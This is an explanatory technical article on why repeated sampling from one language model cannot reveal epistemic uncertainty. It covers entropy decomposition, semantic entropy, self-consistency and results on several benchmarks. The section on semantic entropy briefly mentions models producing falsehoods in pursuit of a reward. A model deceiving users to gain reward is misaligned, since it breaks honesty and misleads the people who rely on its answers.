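# Why repeated sampling from one model cannot reveal uncertainty the model does not represent

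## What repeated samples measure, and the two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification attaches a measure of doubt to a prediction. For a large language model, the aim is to give each answer a number that helps a user decide whether to rely on it. An easy and popular way to get this number is repeated sampling, which means giving the same model the same prompt many times and counting how often the answers agree. What that count measures depends on how the model produces an answer.

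### From weights to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed in use. For a given prompt the network computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the procedure, a decoding rule then picks a token, appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text until the answer ends. If $x$ is the prompt, $w$ the weights and $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

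$$p(y \mid x, w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, w)$$

With the prompt and the weights fixed, this is one definite probability distribution over all possible answers, the model's predictive distribution. Nothing in it is random. Chance enters only when the decoding rule picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and so, in principle, returns the same text every time. Other rules draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually after some adjustment. Top-p sampling discards the improbable tail of the vocabulary first. Temperature, written $\tau$, divides every logit $z_i$ before the softmax:

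$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose the answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 the network gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. With the same weights, the probability of "yes" rises to 84% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 60% at temperature 2. An agreement rate therefore means little without the decoding settings.

Each run starts from the same prompt with fresh random numbers and has no access to the text of other runs. Given the prompt and the weights, the answers are therefore independent draws from one distribution. (Asking again in the same conversation is different, because the first answer is then part of the prompt.) The share of $k$ runs that return a particular answer estimates that answer's probability $p$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. More runs reduce this error but do not change the distribution. For an answer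 with a probability of 70%, the standard error is about eleven percentage points with sixteen runs and about one with 1,600.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces variation in a model's output to four sources: the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the decoding process. Ordinary repeated sampling keeps the input and weights fixed, which also fixes the probability of every possible continuation, so all the variation among the samples comes from decoding.

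The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, and the one on which most of the later methods build, is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, a 70/30 split has 0.88, and a distribution with all its probability on one answer has 0. For free text, the entropy depends on what counts as one answer. "10 cents" and "$0.10" have the same meaning but are different token sequences, so they count as disagreement when entropy is computed over raw sequences. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, adds that the length of the answer biases scores built from token probabilities.

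### Reading agreement as confidence

Many users of repeated sampling treat the share of matching answers as the probability that the answer is correct. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call the premise behind this "sampling faithfulness". They distinguish how often a model generates each answer from a credence, the probability that a coherent set of beliefs would assign to that answer being correct. Sampling estimates the generation frequencies without further assumptions, but it estimates the credence only if the two coincide. Matta and colleagues note that the literature on agreement between samples usually assumes this without stating it. They do not assume that a model has a coherent credence to estimate.

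A confidence score from any source can be checked for calibration. It is calibrated if 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. This requirement is weaker than it sounds. If a model is right on 70% of a set of questions, a program that attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated on that set, as Matta and colleagues note, but it doesn't help find the wrong answers. A score can also be calibrated over a whole benchmark and badly off on one topic within it.

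AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Giving every answer 70% confidence yields an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, while perfect separation yields 1. Only the ranking matters, so halving every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though it would make well-calibrated confidences too low. Calibration and AUROC both depend on whether the answers are right, not on the reason for the uncertainty.

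### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the question, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more data or a better model could supply. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds that a tossed coin will land heads, and the same odds that "kichwa" means head rather than tail. A dictionary would show that "kichwa" means head, but it would not help predict the toss.

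Both kinds of uncertainty arise in language models. A request for a story or a line of dialogue has many equally good responses, and Ou and colleagues class the resulting variation as aleatoric. Their examples of epistemic uncertainty are questions about niche technical subjects and about events after the training data ends. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Retrieving a document can fill a gap in knowledge, whereas a vague request calls for asking the user to clarify.

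The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends, however, on what one takes as fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of objects that overlap when a learner sees only one measurement of each object. No amount of data on that measurement will tell the classes apart in the region of overlap, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. A second measurement may supply the missing information and separate the classes completely, but it also makes the problem harder to learn, so the learner needs more data and epistemic uncertainty goes up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who hold that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

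Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the class of models as much as on the inputs. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Even with infinite data, the best line misses the curve. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because no other straight line would reduce it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would. Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that the distinction breaks down in conversation. The ambiguity in "Who won the match?" is irreducible if the system has only the prompt, but one reply can remove it if the system may ask which match. Calling uncertainty aleatoric therefore requires specifying the inputs, the class of models, and that the system cannot ask for more information.

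### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well. Bayesian statistics represents this with a posterior over weights, a probability distribution over the settings that remain plausible after seeing the training data $D$. Bayes' rule gives it as $p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\,p(D \mid w)$: the plausibility of a setting before the data, times the probability that it assigns to the data. Averaging the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability, gives one combined prediction $\bar p(y \mid x)$. Its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

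$$\underbrace{H[\bar p(y \mid x)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the answer under each plausible setting of the weights. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is the expected fall in the answer's entropy on learning the right weights. This term is zero when every plausible setting makes the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) gave an early statement of this split for neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*.

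As a numerical example, suppose the weights are a single number, a coin's probability of heads, and we compare three states of knowledge about it.

| What the posterior contains | Averaged chance of heads | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is certainly fair | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible | 50% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
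| The coin has two heads or two tails, with even odds | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The averaged prediction is the same in every row, whether we know that the coin is fair or know nothing about it, and only the spread of the posterior shows the difference.

Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split helps decide where to collect data. In one toy problem, they trained a Bayesian network on 750 noisy points clustered in three regions, with noise that varied by location. Mutual information was highest in the gaps between clusters, where new data would be most informative, but total entropy did not identify the gaps. They then used each quantity to choose new training points for 150 rounds. On a simulated random system, choosing by mutual information gave an average test log-likelihood of 1.18, against 0.57 for total entropy (higher is better). On a problem where the two quantities behaved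 alike, the scores were almost equal, at −2.04 and −2.06.

The split also applies to text, as Malinin and Gales (2020) worked out for translation and speech recognition in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. A vocabulary of $K$ tokens allows $K^L$ sequences of length $L$, far too many to sum over, so they estimate the entropies from samples. They also point out that each weight setting has to produce a whole sequence before the averaging. Averaging the settings' probabilities token by token defines a different distribution, which the formula above does not describe exactly.

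This decomposition requires a distribution over weights, but ordinary training produces only a single setting of them. Kirsch (2024) notes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that a regular network gives point estimates and does not capture uncertainty about the model itself. For a single network, the formula gives a mutual information of exactly zero for every prompt, including prompts on subjects absent from its training data, because there is no other setting of the weights whose predictions could differ. The formula therefore counts all the entropy as aleatoric, and drawing more samples cannot change that.

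A common substitute for draws from the posterior is an ensemble, a finite collection of models or weight settings. The epistemic term becomes the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Even a rough version of this takes a lot of computation for a language model with billions of weights, and outsiders often have no access to the weights.

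### Two meanings of "epistemic uncertainty"

Mutual information measures how much plausible models disagree, and many papers equate epistemic uncertainty with that disagreement. But Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether mutual information is an appropriate measure at all. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat it as an estimate, sometimes a poor one, of the uncertainty that more data would remove.

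Some papers instead use "epistemic uncertainty" for how far one model's prediction $q$ lies from the true distribution of answers $p$. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) derives the measure from prediction error. If a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, its expected loss on a prompt is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can avoid, plus the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$. *DEUP* defines epistemic uncertainty as the second part, the excess risk. For a factual question with one correct answer, the entropy of the true distribution is zero, so the excess risk is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that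 gives the correct answer a probability of 2% has an excess risk of 5.6 bits, however consistently it repeats a wrong one.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, also start from the distance to the truth, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. The true distribution is unknown, so this distance can only be estimated by substituting another distribution for it. They show that the result is mutual information when the averaged prediction is the substitute and the predicting model is drawn at random from the posterior. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead uses answers from other language models as the substitute, and acknowledges that the estimate is only as good as their approximation to the true distribution.

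Disagreement among plausible models is a fair guide to error only when at least one of them is close to the truth. Lahlou and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. They fitted one to points on either side of a gap. The true curve ran well outside the uncertainty band in the gap, and a second fit with five more observations gave a standard deviation of almost zero everywhere. Similarly, language models that learned the same popular misconception can all repeat it, so they show no disagreement despite being far from the truth. Disagreement can also be large when the error is small, because plausible models may differ widely while the one in use happens to be right.

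## Why more samples from one distribution cannot separate ignorance from chance

Two models of a coin are enough to show what repeated sampling misses. Suppose both fit the past data equally well, so each has a posterior probability of one half, and we want to forecast a single toss. In case A, both models give heads a probability of 0.5. In case B, one model gives heads 0.99 and the other gives 0.01. The averaged prediction comes out the same:

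$$\text{A: } \tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \tfrac12(0.99)+\tfrac12(0.01)=0.5$$

Its entropy is therefore 1 bit in both cases. The entropies of the individual models differ. In case A, each model has an entropy of 1 bit. In case B, each has

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx 0.014+0.066\approx 0.08\text{ bits}$$

The mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the models' average entropy. It is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in case A and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits in case B, so by this measure all the uncertainty in case A is aleatoric and nearly all of it in case B is epistemic. But in both cases, 1,000 tosses sampled from the averaged prediction contain about 500 heads, give or take 16.

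*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the general formula. If the two plausible probabilities of heads are $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, the mutual information is $\log 2 - h(\varepsilon)$, where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin with that bias, and it falls to zero as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) writes the same quantity as the average KL divergence of each model's prediction from the averaged prediction. In case B this divergence is 0.92 bits for each model, so if either model is right, the averaged prediction has an excess risk of 0.92 bits. In case A, if the models are right, the excess risk is zero.

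Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Case B scores high because its two models contradict each other. Someone who considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible arguably knows less about the coin, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits.

### How one network arrives at the average

A language model in ordinary use does not average two models, but training can lead its single set of weights to the averaged prediction directly. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, describe a forecaster that gives heads 50% because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Suppose half the coins in its training data land heads 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, and nothing in the input distinguishes them. If the network gives heads a probability of $q$ every time, its average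 loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2 q-\tfrac12\log_2(1-q)$$

The average loss is lowest at $q=0.5$, where it is 1 bit, and rises to 1.74 bits at $q=0.9$ or $q=0.1$. Training therefore pushes the network's prediction toward 50%. Young proves more generally that when a network is trained across many such problems, its prediction converges, with enough training, to the average over everything it cannot distinguish. The 50% forecast also passes every calibration check, because half of the tosses that receive it land heads.

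For a single forced bet, the difference between the cases does not matter. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) considers predictors that output a distribution over probabilities instead of one probability. It proves that if such a predictor is calibrated, the spread of that distribution adds no information about a single outcome beyond its mean. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often use this kind of argument against distinguishing ignorance from chance at all. They reply that a decision-maker can often refuse to decide, or wait and gather information. Waiting helps in case B, where one real toss moves the odds between the two models from even to 99 to 1, but not in case A, where no number of tosses changes the forecast.

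A sampled toss cannot replace a real one because the network generates it from its own 50% probability, without observing the coin. The sample therefore provides no evidence about which of the two models is right.

### What unlimited samples reveal

The coin is a special case of a general limit. Let $p$ be a model's predictive distribution for one prompt. Since repeated samples are independent draws from $p$, the probability of any particular set of $k$ answers is

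$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(y_i)$$

Only $p$ appears on the right-hand side. As $k$ grows, the share of samples that return each answer converges to that answer's probability, so unlimited samples recover $p$ exactly. Once $p is known, further samples add no information about the world, because anyone who knew $p$ could produce them with a random number generator and no access to the model.

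Any score computed from the samples alone therefore depends only on $p$ and sampling noise, and with unlimited samples it becomes a fixed function $f(p)$. If two situations produce the same $p$, the score behaves identically in both. For example, a rule that raises an alarm 80% of the time in case B also raises it 80% of the time in case A. Reading the token probabilities directly removes the sampling noise but still can't distinguish the two cases. Changing the temperature can't either, because it transforms each token distribution by a fixed formula.

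The argument covers self-consistency, semantic entropy and the many scores that compare sampled answers with one another. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that these methods all group a model's outputs and measure how concentrated the groups are, which measures internal consistency, not correctness. The choice of function still matters in practice, because two functions of the same samples can rank questions very differently, even though neither has access to information the samples lack. Using Qwen2.5-32B on a science question set, Chen and Da's group compared the 10% of questions that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the 10% rated most uncertain by a score based on a graph of similarities between answers. Of the questions on at least one list, only 13% were on both.

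Many of these scores use a separate language model to decide which answers mean the same thing. If that model only groups "Paris" with "The capital is Paris", it relabels the samples and the argument still holds. If it also checks the answers against facts of its own, it is a second source of information, and any improvement may come from that source.

Two other papers reach the same conclusion with different examples. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. An output of 0.5 may mean that people are evenly split, or that the network would settle on one animal after more training. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares someone who believes a coin lands heads two thirds of the time with someone who believes it has either two heads or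 two tails, and that two heads is twice as likely. Both give the same forecast for a single toss, but their joint forecasts for several tosses would differ.

### The same prediction with no error or a large one

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, turn this limit into a statement about error. They group answers by meaning, so that a question has $K$ possible answers, and write $p^*$ for the true distribution over them. As in *DEUP*, they define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from $p^*$ to the model's prediction $p$. Their Proposition 3.3 holds that for every $p$ there are two possible truths, $p^*_1$ and $p^*_2$, such that

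$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*_1\,\|\,p)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^*_2\,\|\,p)\ge\log K$$

To prove this, let the first truth be $p^*_1=p$, so the model has the distribution exactly right and its error is zero. Let the second truth, $p^*_2$, put all its probability on the answer to which the model assigns its lowest probability, $p_{\min}$. The error is then $-\log p_{\min}$. Since the $K$ probabilities add up to one, the smallest is at most $1/K$, so $-\log p_{\min}\ge\log K$.

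Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Its error is zero if those are the true frequencies, and 4.3 bits if the only right answer is the one at 5%. Any function $f(p)$ returns the same number in both cases. With four answers, the worst-case error is always at least $\log_2 4=2$ bits. It equals 2 bits only when the model spreads its probability evenly, and it grows as the model becomes more confident.

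With two answers, the errors in bits are as follows.

| Model's prediction | Only the first answer is right | Only the second answer is right | Both are right, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.74 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.33 |

A score computed from samples can identify the row but not the column.

Estimation fails because nobody knows in advance how ambiguous a given question is, not because of the ambiguity itself. The last column also shows this. If a user knew that both answers were equally common, they could calculate the error exactly from $p$, and a confident prediction would be the worrying one. Tomov and colleagues make the same point for any number of equally likely answers.

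The proposition establishes that every prediction could be badly wrong under some possible truth, but not how often this happens. Some function of $p$ may well be correlated with error over a large set of questions with known answers. A user can measure that correlation, but only by using the known answers, which are outside information. The definition of error is also debatable for ambiguous questions. A model that names the same one of two acceptable answers 99% of the time has an error of 2.33 bits, although it would never mislead a user who wants any acceptable answer.

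### Mixed uncertainty and absent uncertainty

These results describe two different ways for a sample-based score to fail, and they call for different remedies.

When a question has several correct answers, the true distribution $p$ is spread out, and the spread in a model's answers can mix ignorance with ambiguity. Tomov and colleagues contrast two questions about diabetes. The hormone that people with type 1 diabetes lack is insulin, but a medication for type 2 diabetes could be metformin, a sulfonylurea or several others. A model that divides its answers among the type 2 drugs may be reproducing the true variety, whereas the same division among hormones would be a sign of ignorance. Another of their questions asks for one princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimate from Wikipedia that the true distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, so a model that matches it has no error and an entropy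 of about 0.9 bits. A model that splits its answers 67/33 between two possible birthplaces of one person has the same entropy, even though only one birthplace can be correct.

A reply can have low probability even when the model knows the answer, because other replies would also be acceptable. Johnson and colleagues give the example of asking a model to say something about digit 5,641 of π. The probability of "That is 7" may be low because the model has not learned the digit, or because it could equally well have replied that the digit is odd. Grouping replies by meaning does not distinguish these cases, since the two replies mean different things and can both be true.

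*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this mixing in the model Gemma-3-12b-Instruct. Correct responses received higher uncertainty scores when a question had several valid answers than when it had only one, and their scores overlapped more with those of wrong responses. A user who rejects answers with uncertainty scores above some threshold would therefore discard more correct ones.

In the other failure, $p$ is peaked on a wrong answer, and the samples do not reveal the model's ignorance. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 99%. The chance that twenty samples all return it is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. With a hundred samples that chance falls to 37%, so a user will probably see another answer. But the extra samples only help establish that the model's confidence is 99%, and a model that gives 99% to the right answer produces the same pattern. The entropy is 0.08 bits either way,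 while the error is 0.01 bits if the favoured answer is right and at least 6.64 bits if it is wrong.

Even a perfect method for dividing the entropy of $p$ into aleatoric and epistemic parts would miss a confident error, because $p$ then has almost no entropy to divide. Image classifiers make confident errors too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test photographs that EfficientNet misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 88%.

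Samples can also fail to show that a question is ambiguous. If a question has two readings and the model always adopts the same one, its answers agree. *Why Don't You Know?* found that uncertainty scores were lower for underspecified questions than for wrongly answered ones. Agreement among samples can therefore hide the need to ask the user what they meant or to look something up.

### Why entropy often works anyway

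Entropy is sometimes informative, which helps explain why sample-based scores became popular. Tomov and colleagues also prove two theorems that explain why these scores succeed on ordinary question-answering benchmarks, where each question has one right answer $y^*$. In this setting, the model's error is $-\log p(y^*)$. Assuming one right answer rules out most of the harmless explanations for a spread-out prediction.

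Their Theorem 3.1 concerns high entropy. Suppose the model's most probable answer has probability $\alpha$. The entropy is largest when the remaining $1-\alpha$ is divided evenly among the other $K-1$ answers, which gives

$$H_{\max}(\alpha)=-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{K-1}$$

This maximum falls as $\alpha$ rises. An entropy of at least $\delta$ therefore puts a ceiling on the top probability, namely the value $\alpha_\delta$ at which $H_{\max}(\alpha_\delta)=\delta$. The right answer cannot exceed the ceiling either, so

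$$H(p)\ge\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{error}\ge-\log\alpha_\delta$$

With four possible answers and an entropy of at least 1.5 bits, no answer can have a probability above about 65%, so the error is at least 0.63 bits whichever answer is right. This minimum error shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. With 1,000 possible answers, the same entropy allows a top probability of 90%, and the minimum error drops to 0.16 bits.

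Theorem 3.2 gives only a probabilistic guarantee when entropy is low. If the entropy is at most $\delta$, with $\delta$ no greater than 1 bit, the top answer has a probability of at least $\gamma_\delta$, which is the probability of the more likely side of a coin with entropy $\delta$. For $\delta=0.08$ bits, $\gamma_\delta$ is 0.99. If the top answer is right, the error is at most $-\log\gamma_\delta$, which is close to zero. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most $1-\gamma_\delta$, so the error is at least $-\log(1-\gamma_\delta)$, or 6.64 bits in this example. The error can therefore be either small or very large when entropy is low, and $p$ alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

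What limits the large errors is the model's average loss over many questions, $\bar{\mathcal L}=\mathbb{E}[-\log p(y^*)]$. Each confident error adds at least $-\log(1-\gamma_\delta)$ to the sum, and no question can make a negative contribution to offset it. Hence

$$\Pr(\text{low entropy and wrong})\times\big(-\log(1-\gamma_\delta)\big)\le\bar{\mathcal L}$$

Dividing by the share of predictions with low entropy gives the theorem:

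$$\Pr\big(\text{error}\le-\log\gamma_\delta\,\big|\,H(p)\le\delta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\bar{\mathcal L}}{-\log(1-\gamma_\delta)\,\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)}$$

If a model has an average loss of 0.5 bits and makes 60% of its predictions with an entropy of at most 0.08 bits, at most $0.5/(6.64\times0.6)$, or about 12.5%, of those confident predictions can be wrong. If the average loss is 2 bits, the limit rises to about 50%. If the average loss is 0.5 bits but only 5% of predictions are that confident, the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain how many of them can be wrong.

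The two theorems are consistent with Proposition 3.3 because they add information that $p$ does not contain. The assumption of one right answer excludes the case where a spread-out prediction matches the truth. Low average loss makes it rare for a confident model to assign very low probability to the true answer. Together, these two conditions force entropy to correlate with error. This is why, in Tomov and colleagues' tests, entropy ranked errors well on trivia questions but did little better than chance once questions had several right answers.

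To apply the theorem, a user needs an average loss $\bar{\mathcal L}$ measured on questions with known answers that resemble their own. A model with a loss of 0.5 bits over a broad benchmark may have a loss of 4 bits on an obscure subject, where the same calculation guarantees nothing even if 60% of the predictions are confident. Even where the theorem applies, it limits how many confident errors there are but does not help the user find them.

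### Information from outside the distribution

The argument applies to one prompt, one set of weights and the outputs alone. Changing any of these supplies information that further samples cannot.

A reworded prompt has its own predictive distribution, and comparing several wordings can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing. Song (2026), in *Relational Response Fields*, analyses how far such comparisons can go. Related prompts impose relations on their answers: two paraphrases should get the same answer, and doubling every quantity in a sum should double the result. If $z$ is the list of answers, a matrix $D$ measures how far they violate these relations. An error $h$ that respects all of them satisfies $Dh=0$, so

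$$D(z+h)=Dz$$

Song uses the term "consistency blindness" for the inability of a consistency check to distinguish consistently wrong answers from true ones. For example, a model that gives the same wrong founding date for a city under every wording violates no consistency relation. When Song added a shared error of this kind to a simulation, the measured violation stayed at zero to within rounding. Repeating the same relations sixteen times did not make errors easier to recover. Recovery required independent evidence, which Song calls anchors, such as a trusted label or the result of running a program. Song also tested real models on 128 arithmetic problems. For about 8% of the problems, none of the candidate answers from Qwen2.5-14B was right, so comparing them could not have found the right answer.

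Internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, are another source of information. Two prompts can lead to the same $p$ through different activations, so the activations may contain information that the output has lost. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) describes training small classifiers, called probes, on a small language model's activations to predict whether a larger model would be confident about the next token. Where the larger model is confident, the training label marks the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. These labels depend on the larger model, which can be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues' proofs do not extend to activations, but the probes in their experiments also lost much of their accuracy on ambiguous questions.

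A model with different weights gives a second predictive distribution for the same prompt. In the coin example, the disagreement in case B is visible when we look at the two models separately instead of averaging them. Chen and Da's group therefore exempt ensembles from their criticism, but observe that most practitioners have abandoned them because training and running several large models is expensive. Disagreement can also mislead, since Tomov and colleagues prove that it can be large on an ambiguous question even when the averaged prediction is exactly right. The models in an ensemble must also differ from one another. Young shows that the training that leads one network to hedge at 50% can lead every member to do the same, and an ensemble whose members all give heads a probability of 0.5 looks exactly like case A.

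## How well agreement among samples predicts a correct answer

Agreement among samples is a less useful sign of correctness the more often a model gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. Self-consistency and semantic entropy, the two best-known ways of scoring agreement, did well in their original tests, but later tests on harder questions have given weaker results.

### Voting over sampled answers

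*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed self-consistency as a way to improve accuracy in chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before the answer. The user samples many responses, extracts the final answer from each (such as the first number after "The answer is") and takes the most frequent one. The share of samples that gave this answer can also serve as a confidence score.

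The method relies on correct reasoning reaching the same answer and faulty reasoning reaching different ones. In one test problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding with Google's PaLM-540B gave 40 miles because the response didn't subtract the last 15. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer of 25 miles in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

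On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the response, adjusted for length, did no better, because these probabilities were nearly the same for all responses. But the share of samples that agreed on an answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and Wang and colleagues suggested using it as an uncertainty estimate.

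Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, measured how well agreement among ten samples predicts a correct answer. On GSM8K, agreement had an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama3-8B and 0.82 for GPT-4o. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real Google searches, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.69. On every dataset they tried, agreement was a better predictor than the probability the model stated when asked.

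### Grouping answers by meaning

Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning. They sample ten answers at temperature 1 and put two in the same group if, according to a second language model, each implies the other in the context of the question. The probability of a group is the sum of its answers' length-adjusted probabilities. For models that do not expose probabilities, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group instead. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities.

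One of their example questions asks for the target of the drug sotorasib, which is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose ten samples come out like this:

| Meaning | Wordings in the samples | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (right) | "KRAS G12C" three times, "It targets KRAS G12C" twice, "The G12C mutant of KRAS" once | 6 |
| KRAS G12D (wrong) | "KRAS G12D" twice, "It targets KRAS G12D" once | 3 |
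| EGFR (wrong) | "EGFR" once | 1 |

The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6-0.3\log_2 0.3-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 1.30\text{ bits}$$

Treating the six wordings as six different answers would give an entropy of 2.45 bits. Self-consistency applied to the groups would return KRAS G12C with 60% confidence. If all ten samples had named KRAS G12D, in any wording, the semantic entropy would be zero and the confidence 100%.

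Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the raw text. The step that groups answers by meaning sometimes caused false alarms. When LLaMA 2 dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different answers and flagged an error.

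The method is designed to detect what Farquhar's group call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. The term excludes consistent errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods a model produces in pursuit of a reward. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The group also did not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Consistent errors count as misses in the AUROC of 0.79, so inconsistent errors must have made up a large part of the mistakes in these tests.

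That proportion can change as models improve. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), errors that a model repeats across samples stay as common or become more common as models get larger. Four kinds of error detector, including some that do not use agreement, had trouble finding them.

### Agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement among samples as a confidence score. For a course assignment, 53 graduate students each drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, using prompts they wrote themselves, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

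Ding computed the rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the most frequent answer was right. It was positive for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlations were higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest on both. The GPQA results show that a threshold on agreement can achieve little. An entry here is one student's 50 samples for one question, and it is wrong if its most frequent answer is wrong.

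| Model | Mean agreement | Wrong, all entries | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 79% | 42% | 59% | 28% |
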